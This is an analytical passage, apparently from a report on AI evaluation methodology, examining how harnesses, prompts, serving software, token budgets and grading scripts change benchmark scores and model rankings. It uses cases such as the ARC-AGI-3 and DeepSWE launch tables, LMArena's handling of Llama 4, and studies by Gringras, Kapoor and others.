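Reports of agent results can also leave out the harness. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. All three companies published a score on DeepSWE v1.1, an agent benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The table draws on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

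| Model | DeepSWE score | Conditions its developer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Best score at any effort level, in a research environment or through the API |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Maximum reasoning effort, average of five trials |

The companies ran this benchmark separately, and none of the three documents names the harness. Muse Spark leads Astra by only one or two tasks out of 113, but as Marie (2026) points out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, a reader who sorted the scores would conclude that Muse Spark is the best model for agentic coding, with Fable far behind. Fable's eight-point deficit is larger but just as hard to interpret. Anthropic says that some of DeepSWE's hidden tests accept only solutions that resemble a single reference answer, and that these tests failed Fable for writing more thorough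 code than the task required. Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, and nobody outside the company can check how many points it accounts for.

The tables mix results from different sources. Marie found that Google, which released Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same week, took most rivals' scores from their developers and from public leaderboards, and that Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from a leaderboard. OpenAI's figure for Fable is the same as Anthropic's. Quoting a published score is reasonable when the test conditions match, but they didn't match on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows.

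| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| The publisher's own new model | 31.4% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

Comparisons with Opus 5, which appears in both tables, suggest that Astra is ahead of Muse Spark. Astra beats Opus 5 by 14.5 points in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark trails Opus 5 slightly in Meta's. But every score in Meta's table is much higher, so comparing the new models' scores directly would put Muse Spark (49.6%) eight points ahead of Astra (41.4%). Marie suspects the tables differ in the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budget or scoring.

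The Terminal-Bench 4.0 results, for work in a command-line environment, show how the harness can be omitted when a score is reported in another document. In the detailed section of its system card, Anthropic explained that Fable's 55.8% came from Claude Code, its own coding tool, and that the 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a public leaderboard that ran Sol in OpenAI's tool, Codex. Each score is therefore for a model and its harness together. Anthropic's summary table has the rounded figures and OpenAI's launch table has the exact ones, but neither table includes the harnesses.

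OpenAI's table also puts Astra first on this benchmark, with 57.9%. Anthropic had published a higher score, 60.9%, for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable but fewer safeguards. OpenAI left that score out of its table, though it used Mythos scores to represent Fable on two other benchmarks. Astra therefore leads Fable, the only one of the two Anthropic configurations the public can use, but trails Mythos, which is the more relevant comparison for someone asking which developer has trained the stronger model.

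An extra instruction can affect a score as much as a tool can. FrontierCode has 150 programming tasks and fails any solution that changes files outside the task's scope. Anthropic noticed that Fable lost points this way when it reasoned for longer, and that an instruction to be brief reduced the problem. It reported Fable's scores without that instruction, as in the official test. OpenAI ran Astra with a message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. On the extended version of the benchmark, Astra scored 64.5% and Fable 63.6%. OpenAI disclosed the message in a footnote, and said that a similar one is part of Codex and that it had not optimised the wording for the test. Including the message is therefore fair when measuring Codex, but the 0.9-point lead is a poor basis for ranking Astra above Fable, which was tested without a comparable instruction.

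On the same page, OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". OpenAI's coding table has six rows, and Astra trails an older Claude model on three of them by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The table does not include Muse Spark. Meta was more cautious, saying that its model "performs competitively with frontier models" on several coding tests.

OpenAI also changed some of its numbers after publication, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). On a test of writing exploits for recent software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol's score went from 5.5% to 11.5% and then back to 5.5%. A note on the page now says that the benchmark's limit of 300 turns held the model back and that it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits, so the inference budget alone doubled the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*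 adds that Fable's score on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83% (OpenAI's table now has 87.8%). Not every change favoured Astra. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while the model version, harness and grading are still changing.

### How the harness dropped out of a 99.9% score

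ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented case from that week, because ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, published results from two harnesses on launch day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and models are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every developer's model. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The second result cost less ($19,000 compared with $26,000), so a bigger budget can't explain the higher score.

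| Publication | What it printed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's results page | 62.7% and 99.9%, each with its harness | |
| OpenAI's launch page | 99.9% for Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote on Astra's harness | The 62.7%, and the fact that Sol's score came from the standard harness |
| The Next Web's launch article | 99.9%, where the predecessor "scored just 7.8%" | Any mention of a harness |

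In a footnote, OpenAI described its harness as one that "changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but the footnote omits the 37-point difference those settings made. The page also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who said that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. That figure also comes from the second harness, which the quotation doesn't mention. The Next Web (2026) then repeated the comparison without the footnote. After a few days of further coverage revealed the problem, the outlet acknowledged that its launch article had left out the caveat.

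Journalists could report the test condition along with the score. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported both results on launch day, and the rest of the headline mentions the much higher score with a custom adapter.

Astra leads Sol by a wide margin in both harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The nearest comparison in OpenAI's harness is 99.9% to 38.3%, although Sol's score comes from the public set of games, where it also did better in the standard harness (13.3%). These leads are between 50 and 65 points, while OpenAI's table shows a lead of 92. The comparison with Claude Opus 5 is less secure. OpenAI's table has Opus 5 at 30.2%, but according to The Next Web, the same model went from that score to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Astra scores about twice as high as Opus 5 in the standard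 harness, but the two may score about the same on this benchmark when each has a specially built harness.

The broadest claim based on the 99.9% result was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived or was close. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to draw that conclusion, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and lack real-world complexity.

### The case for showing each model at its best

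Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI had defended the use of its own harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game, yet it could barely play ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI's researchers read the logs, they found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also discarded the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long histories, and its products work that way. With the settings for both turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

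The argument is that a test should not disable something that the model was trained to rely on and that every customer gets. This is a good reason not to treat 13.3% as a measure of what Sol can do. Meta's practice strengthens the argument. Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* quotes the company's statement that it trained Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding tool so that the two would work best in combination. A neutral harness is unfamiliar to such a model, so a low score there may be a poor measure of its usefulness.

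Two older cases show how much a developer's own harness can add to a model's score. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, Claude Opus 4.5 has published scores of 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent must reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Kapoor and colleagues had tested models with CORE-Agent, a harness designed for those tasks. In late 2025, Kapoor reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, and then 95% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, although only the harness and the grading had changed between these scores, not the model's weights.

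"Solved" was a fair word for a claim about what AI can do. Scores from each model's best set-up support such claims and comparisons between complete products, but they do not establish that one model is better than another in general.

A launch table can favour the new model even when it reports rivals at their highest settings. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a generous rule for the first Muse Spark: the company used the more favourable of each rival's published score and Meta's own reproduction, with every model at its highest reasoning setting. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* takes rivals' scores from their developers, by default at the maximum setting. Both rules guard against deliberately understating a competitor, but neither gives the competitor what the new model usually gets, which, as Marie notes, can include the latest harness and a long search for good settings.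 When OpenAI compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, it did not give Sol, its own older model, the two settings it had recommended in July.

ARC Prize keeps both tests and publishes both results with labels, because a shared harness and a developer's own harness measure different things. OpenAI seems to accept this distinction in some places. When it compared how often different companies' models cause harm while operating a computer, it ran them all in one generic harness "for a fair comparison".

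### Llama 4 and the variants nobody could download

A public leaderboard with one set of rules should avoid these problems, but only if it ranks the model people can use. On LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but readers of the ranking saw the Llama 4 name near the top. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version around 32nd.

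LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. It published a sample of the votes so people could look at the answers, added the public version to the ranking and tightened its rules. The Next Web notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged the results. Meta had left it unclear which model was being ranked, and more detail about prompts or voting rules would not have fixed that.

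Singh, Nan and colleagues then argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one model. They found that LMArena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the score they chose, and they counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Because the scores are noisy, publishing only the highest one inflates a company's result even if all its variants are equally good. They also argued that large companies received far more of the voting data, which those companies could use to tune later models to the preferences of the site's users.

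LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. It replied that any developer could ask for tests before a release, that such tests help developers find the version people prefer, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models nobody else could try. However, it said it would change how it chooses which models to show to voters. The reply has some merit, because a company that tests ten versions and releases the best one offers a better product than if it had picked at random. But the winning version's score is still likely to be somewhat too high, and a reader of the leaderboard cannot tell whether that version was the only one tested or the best of 27.

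### When the tasks are the problem

With SWE-bench Verified, the claim fails at a later stage, when a benchmark score is taken as a measure of the skill. Each task gives the model a real bug report or change request from an open-source project and checks the model's code with the project's own tests. OpenAI introduced this human-checked selection of tasks in August 2024, and for a year and a half the leading companies used it to advertise their models' programming ability. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how an engineering director might read "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganise a team around it.

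In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark as a measure of the strongest models and gave three reasons. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct repairs that did not match an unstated detail, such as a function name. Others were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task had never mentioned. Because the tasks had long been public, a high score could also partly reflect what a model had seen in training. The first two faults understate models' ability, while the third overstates it. A model that has memorized the original repair can also pass a narrow or wide test that a capable model without that exposure would fail, so the faults can change the ranking as well as the scores.

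OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July 2026 it had engineers review the benchmark's public tasks, concluded that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model could hardly reach 80% without passing some of them. Perhaps it had memorized the solutions, or the tests accepted wrong answers. Not every company stopped reporting SWE-bench Pro scores right away, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card opens its capabilities table with Fable's 81.2% on the benchmark.

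Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its verdicts without the labels for individual tasks, and wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail. Without those labels, nobody outside the company can recompute the old rankings on the sound tasks and check which models keep their leads.

### How typical these cases are

These cases show that conditions can be dropped at every stage, and by different people. Google's team included a condition in a table but left it out of the abstract. OpenAI put a decisive one in a footnote, and a news outlet left out the footnote. People wrote about these cases because something looked wrong, so they don't show how often this happens. No one would investigate a launch table whose leads all held up, or one whose leads were false but whose developer disclosed too little for anyone to notice. The ARC-AGI-3 case would have been much harder to document if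 ARC Prize had published only one number.

Kapoor and colleagues give a rough indication of how often such errors could occur. Before they ran their own tests, only two of their nine agent benchmarks had results from a single harness for at least four of the models they studied. On the other seven, anyone who ranked those models had to combine scores from different harnesses or leave most of the models out. How many of those rankings were wrong depends on how much a model's score changes with the test conditions, which takes an experiment to measure.

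## Experiments on fixed-input benchmarks: prompt, format and budget

The effect of test conditions is easier to measure on a fixed-input benchmark, because an experimenter can change one setting at a time. The settings left to vary are the wording and layout of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the form of the answer, the script that reads the answer, the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the software or company that runs the model, the token limit and the number of attempts.

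As with harnesses, changing a setting can reorder the models only if it affects their scores unequally. If A leads B by $L$ points, and a new setting changes A's score by $\Delta_A$ and B's by $\Delta_B$, the new lead is $L + \Delta_A - \Delta_B$. A setting that lowers A's score by three points and leaves B's unchanged reverses any lead smaller than three points. An experiment that shows a single model's score is fragile therefore can't show whether the ranking is fragile too.

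### Rewording the prompt

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the prompt's layout, such as punctuation, spacing and capital letters, and kept its meaning the same. For each task they measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts. Their search covered 320 layouts and 53 tasks.

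| Model | Median spread | Spread on the most sensitive quarter of tasks | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 17.1 points | 29.2 or more | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 points | 14.8 or more | 56.2 |

On at least one task, LLaMA-2-70B was either quite good or nearly useless depending on the layout. But a spread compares the best and worst layouts and tends to grow as researchers try more of them, so two layouts picked at random would usually differ by less. GPT-3.5 seems less sensitive to layout, though some of that may come from how its answers were scored. For LLaMA, the researchers took the answer with the highest probability. They couldn't see all of GPT-3.5's probabilities, so they checked whether its text began with the exact answer.

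Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions and found that both scores and rankings differed notably from those of the usual test with one prompt. They recommend comparing models by their average score over many prompts for someone who wants a robust model, and by each model's score with its best prompt for someone building one application who can tune the wording. The two measures can produce different rankings. For example, if A scores 70 with each of three prompts and B scores 60, 66 and 78 (invented numbers), A leads by two points on average, but B leads by eight when each model gets its best prompt.

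Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, reordered the answer options on popular multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and changed the method of selecting the model's answer. Some models moved by as many as eight places in the rankings. Where many models have nearly the same score, a shift of a point or two may be enough to move a model that far.

These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones seem less sensitive to neutral rewording. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, described how four popular testing libraries handle GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each library uses a different prompt, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied prompts and temperatures for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The difference, about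 twelve questions, was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. The test could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, and because it covered only one model, it cannot show whether prompt and temperature affect rankings.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, provides some evidence on several current models. In a side experiment, Gringras added a request to reason step by step and changed nothing else in the prompt. On 200 questions, the scores of five models changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 stayed first, second and third. Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which had been one point apart, swapped places.

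Instructions that push towards a particular answer can lower some models' scores much more than others'. Gringras put 300 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, through a chain of four calls to the model. With mild instructions, no model's score moved by more than four points. With instructions to look aggressively for bias, Opus's score fell from 96.3% to 94.0% and Mistral Large 2's from 88.7% to 66.7%. In many of the new errors, the model responded that it was impossible to tell, although the passage contained the answer. The order of the six models barely changed, but the gap between first and last grew from under 8 points to over 27.

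So a stray colon, which older work found could ruin a score, is probably less of a problem for today's leading models. It is less clear how much rewording the prompt still changes their ranking, because measuring that requires testing many models on many prompts in the same experiment.

### Reading the answer

The script that extracts a model's answer can favour some models because of how they write. Llama 4 tends to reason at length and mention several options before choosing one. When Gringras's script took the last marked answer instead of an earlier one, Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores did not change materially. Those models scored between about 89% and 96%, so taking the earlier answer would have ranked Llama 4 last by a wide margin instead of in the middle.

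Another of Gringras's scripts had a bug that made it accept any capital letter standing alone as an answer, so it read the "I" in "I can determine that" as a choice of option I. Before the fix, there was a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks, one that prompted long answers and one that prompted single letters. Fixing the bug reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found it by reading the raw answers, after a formal check of alternative analyses had missed it.

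Question format also affects scores. Gringras gave five models 220 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once without the options. Removing the options raised the average score by 4.8 points on BBQ, by 5.7 on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and by 19.6 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. It lowered the average MMLU score by 9.2 points. On the sycophancy questions, the effect also differed greatly between models. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. The last column gives results from a larger set of multiple-choice questions.

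| Model | Multiple choice, 70 questions | Open-ended, same 70 questions | Multiple choice, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama 4 | 15.0% | 29.3% | 11.0% |

Gringras points out that GPT-5.2 leads in one format and Opus in the other. But Opus also leads on the 500 multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5.2's lead in the first column may owe more to the choice of 70 questions than to the format. Mistral overtaking DeepSeek is a slightly better example of format changing the ranking, since DeepSeek leads in both multiple-choice columns, though by only 2.4 points in the larger set.

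The comparison changes the grading method along with the format, because a script marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. Some of the 33-point rise for Opus might therefore come from lenient grading. Separating the two effects hardly matters for someone reading a published ranking, where format and grading method usually change together as well, but it does matter for anyone who wants to know what the models would do in conversation.

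### The software and the company behind the model

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested whether the software used to run a model affects its benchmark scores. They ran five small and medium-sized open models on four benchmarks, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and temperature the same, and compared five serving programs with a reference program, transformers. The results below are for three of the models on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

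| Serving software | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 90.8% | 84.2% | 78.5% |
| LMDeploy | 90.5% | 84.5% | 73.5% |
| Ollama | 90.8% | 74.3% | 61.9% |

In Ollama, Llama loses ten points and DeepSeek almost 17, while Qwen3 is unaffected. Pape and colleagues traced most of the loss to two defaults. Ollama inserts an extra marker at the start of the text, which matters only for models whose prompt template already has one. It also penalises repeated words, which is a problem in step-by-step arithmetic, where the same numbers recur. Turning off the penalty raised DeepSeek's score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra marker raised it by 7.4.

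Even so, the order of the three models is the same in every row. Across all the benchmarks, Pape and colleagues found that 19 of 20 combinations of software and benchmark kept the reference order of the five models. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B lost to DeepSeek by 70 correct answers to 71, after winning by 71 to 66 in transformers. When two possible next words are exactly tied, LMDeploy picks one arbitrarily. With that rule changed to match the reference, DeepSeek got seven fewer questions right, more than enough to erase its one-question lead.

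The table also shows that combining scores from different sources can reverse a ranking. Llama beats DeepSeek by about 6 points in transformers and 12 in Ollama, but comparing Llama's Ollama score with DeepSeek's transformers score puts DeepSeek ahead by 4. Readers often can't check for this mismatch. Among 2,257 recent conference papers that ran open models locally and shared no code, only 36% named the serving software.

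The 19 out of 20 is reassuring for comparisons between models as far apart as these, and Pape and colleagues interpret it the same way. It is less reassuring for leading models one point apart, because even after they corrected the defaults, small numerical differences between the programs could still change a GPQA score by as much as 3.5 points, in no consistent direction.

Most people use large models through a company's servers, which adds further conditions to a benchmark result. Epoch AI considers the provider the biggest source of variation in its evaluations, especially for open models, which many companies host. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and found differences between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or unfinished answers, and others enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. One provider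 never received the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at its low, medium and high levels.

Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment. It normally resolves such errors before publishing results, so the differences look larger here than they otherwise would. But the errors do not affect all models equally. Providers ran GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. A new open model may therefore look weaker in its first weeks than it will once providers have fixed their bugs, while a rival available only from its developer avoids most of this problem.

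A provider can supply the wrong model. Gringras discarded 2,000 answers recorded as Gemini 3 Pro's because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Token limits and repeated attempts

Budgets affect scores on question sets as well as on agent tasks. A model that reasons before it answers may run out of tokens before it reaches a conclusion, and one that gets several attempts has more chances to be right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied both effects for the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using results for 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in the same harness.

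Two of the five benchmarks are question sets that the models answered without tools. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers expert knowledge in many fields. HealthBench Hard consists of medical conversations, and a language model grades the responses against doctors' criteria. The models could submit up to 999 answers to each question. In half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and in the other half only an acknowledgement. Under these rules HLE is no longer strictly a fixed-input benchmark, because a model's earlier answers become part of its later input.

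| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the experiment | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable, since the budget grew almost eightyfold for HLE and nearly doubled for SWE-bench Pro. FrontierMath had only 12 problems. But the budget for HealthBench grew even more than the one for HLE and results hardly improved, so a bigger budget doesn't help on every benchmark.

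The scoring rule explains part of the gain on HLE. A run counted as successful if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 points without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option. When they scored only the first or last answer from the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

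The average gains don't show whether the ranking changed. McFadyen and colleagues focus on differences between older and newer models, and their rank correlations can be converted into counts of the 15 possible pairs among six models. With the largest budget, the newer model scored higher in 13 pairs on HLE, but on HealthBench it did so in only 8, about as many as expected by chance. The newer model gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens in 12 pairs on FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but in only 8 on HLE. A tight budget therefore hides part of the newer models' lead on the two tool-using benchmarks, but there is little sign that it favours either generation on HLE.

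A longer single run can widen the gap between model generations, but more runs tend to narrow it. The researchers also divided a fixed budget among ten separate runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded. On HLE this raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6%, and the older model gained more in 11 of the 15 pairs.

The number of attempts a model gets, or the way its answers are combined, could reverse a close ranking. Suppose model A always solves the same half of the questions and never the rest, while model B always solves 40% and has a one-in-five chance on each attempt at another 20%. With one attempt per question, A leads by 50% to 44%. If a model gets ten attempts and needs only one to be correct, B has an 89% chance on each of the uncertain questions and leads by 58% to 50%. Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on MMLU depended on how Google combined 32 answers into one.

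Comparing models at the same budget avoids giving one more chances than another, but somebody still has to choose that budget, and the lead may change at a different one. Published scores often omit basic details of the budget. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget and 28 did not specify the number of submissions.

### Question sets inside a harness

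Gringras's main experiment connects the two kinds of evaluation by putting ordinary benchmark questions through the kinds of harness that agents use. Six models answered 2,617 questions in each of four set-ups, giving 62,808 answers, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions. The questions came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, the sycophancy test and a test of whether models refuse the right requests.

| Set-up | What happens to the question | Safe or correct answers |
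|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can use a calculator, a notepad and a text search before it answers | 75.1% |
| Critic | A second copy of the model reviews the answer, and the first may revise it | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls answer parts of the question, and a final call combines them | 68.6% |

Map-reduce is the only harness with a large average effect, and much of that effect seems to come from the answer format. When map-reduce splits up a multiple-choice question, it usually drops the answer options, so the separate calls work on open-ended questions and only the final call sees the options. Gringras restored the options to the separate calls for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost score for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

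The experiment with matched formats supports a similar explanation. One harness in it showed the whole question to three separate calls and combined their answers. With multiple choice, the models got 772 of 1,100 answers right both with and without this harness. With open-ended questions, they got 837 right with it and 843 without it. A harness that leaves the question intact may therefore make little difference to the average. But the main harness used map-reduce, so this result doesn't establish that map-reduce would be harmless if the format stayed the same.

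Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the averages. The critic raised scores by 4.1 points on TruthfulQA and lowered them by 7.6 on BBQ. On the 500 sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the five-model average by less than half a point, yet Opus fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The questions were the same, but the change of harness moved Opus from first place to third, behind GPT-5.2 and Mistral.

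Rankings also changed between benchmarks, though mainly in the lower half. On 300 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA, asked directly, Opus came first, Gemini second and GPT-5.2 third on both. Llama 4 was fourth on BBQ and last on TruthfulQA, and Mistral was the other way round. Gringras cautions that Opus helped build the test software, so someone should repeat the study with software built using another model.

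Gringras reports that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of harness only 0.5%. A hard benchmark lowers every model's score, so this comparison has limited bearing on rankings. The interaction between model and benchmark is more relevant and accounts for 1.9%, slightly more than the 1.5% for differences between models in general. Which model looks safest overall therefore depends a good deal on which benchmarks are averaged. Gringras also estimated the reliability of such an average, meaning the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the models, at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only five models, the confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.88, too wide to show whether the average is useless or good.

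The model-harness interaction explains another 0.5%, a small share, but a harness had little to do on these questions. In the ReAct set-up, the models used a tool in about a quarter of the records for which Gringras had tool-use data. In the rest, the harness passed on the question and collected the answer, much as an ordinary benchmark script would.

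## Experiments on agents: same model, different harness

Most of Gringras's questions made little use of the harnesses. Agents depend on the harness at every step, so changing it may matter much more. To test this, researchers run the same models on the same tasks in several harnesses.

### The same models in two harnesses

Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models with different harnesses for part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They built common software that starts each task in its own environment, logs every call to the model and passes the result to the benchmark's grader. They tested nine models, some at two reasoning settings, on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Most benchmarks had one harness, usually built for that kind of task. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, and on CORE-Bench Hard, they also ran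 a "generalist" harness, which has the same set-up for every benchmark.

| Model | Software repair, SWE-Agent | Software repair, generalist | CORE-Bench, CORE-Agent | CORE-Bench, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 51% | 36% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 50% | 2% | 27% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 27% | 11% |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 24% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 2% | 33% | 22% |
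| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

On software repair, switching from SWE-Agent to the generalist harness lowers o4-mini's score by 48 points and takes o3 from 23 solved tasks out of 50 to none. DeepSeek V3 trails o3 by 22 points in SWE-Agent but leads it by 10 in the generalist harness. The drops for o4-mini and o3 are far too large to be chance, but the 12-point drop for Opus could be, since the team ran most combinations only once and a score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points.

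The zero is weak evidence of o3's ability to repair software, because o3 fixed nearly half of the same bugs in the other harness. It seems more likely to reflect a problem in how the model, the harness and the grader worked together. On CORE-Bench, o3 lost only two points in the same generalist harness and o4-mini gained nine, so the harness could evidently reach these models and run their tool calls. The problem must be specific to the repair tasks, perhaps in how the harness let models edit code or submit the finished repair. It also affected OpenAI's models more than Claude models. On the repair tasks in the generalist harness, all five OpenAI configurations scored 12% or less, while the four Claude configurations scored between 24% and 46%.

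Kapoor and colleagues ran into many faults of this kind. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it withdrew a setting that many harnesses included in their requests, so those harnesses didn't work with the new models until someone updated them. If a harness exceeds a provider's rate limit and fails without reporting an error, the grader counts the unfinished task as a wrong answer. Agents on AssistantBench, a web-search benchmark, are supposed to return a blank if they can't find the answer, but the harness prompted them to return an answer and mark it as false. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader counted as an attempted answer.

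A faulty harness can raise scores, too. The official harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, showed models a few worked examples, some of which came from the test itself. The team discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, when it searched the logs with a language model. It then discarded the results.

Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, gives a better idea of how much the fit between model and harness ordinarily matters, because no model's score collapsed in either of its two harnesses. GPT-5 scored 42% in SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and 32% in Browser-Use. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 37% and 40%. GPT-5 therefore leads by five points in SeeAct and trails by eight in Browser-Use. All four Claude configurations did better in Browser-Use, and four of the five OpenAI configurations did better in SeeAct. This pattern is harder to attribute to chance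 than any single gap, although configurations from one company are not fully independent evidence.

### Three close models, three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran three models in each of three harnesses to test their thesis that the harness often matters at least as much as the model. They designed the harnesses themselves to reduce the problem that existing ones differ in dozens of ways and come from different teams with different budgets.

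The *minimal* harness adds every past step to the model's context, passes on raw error messages and never retries a failed tool call. The *improved* harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools, explains errors in a structured form and retries temporary failures. The *full* harness also checks the model's work after each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each model had 50 steps per task and attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each harness. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

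| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Variance across harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 13.7 |
| Variance across models | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | |

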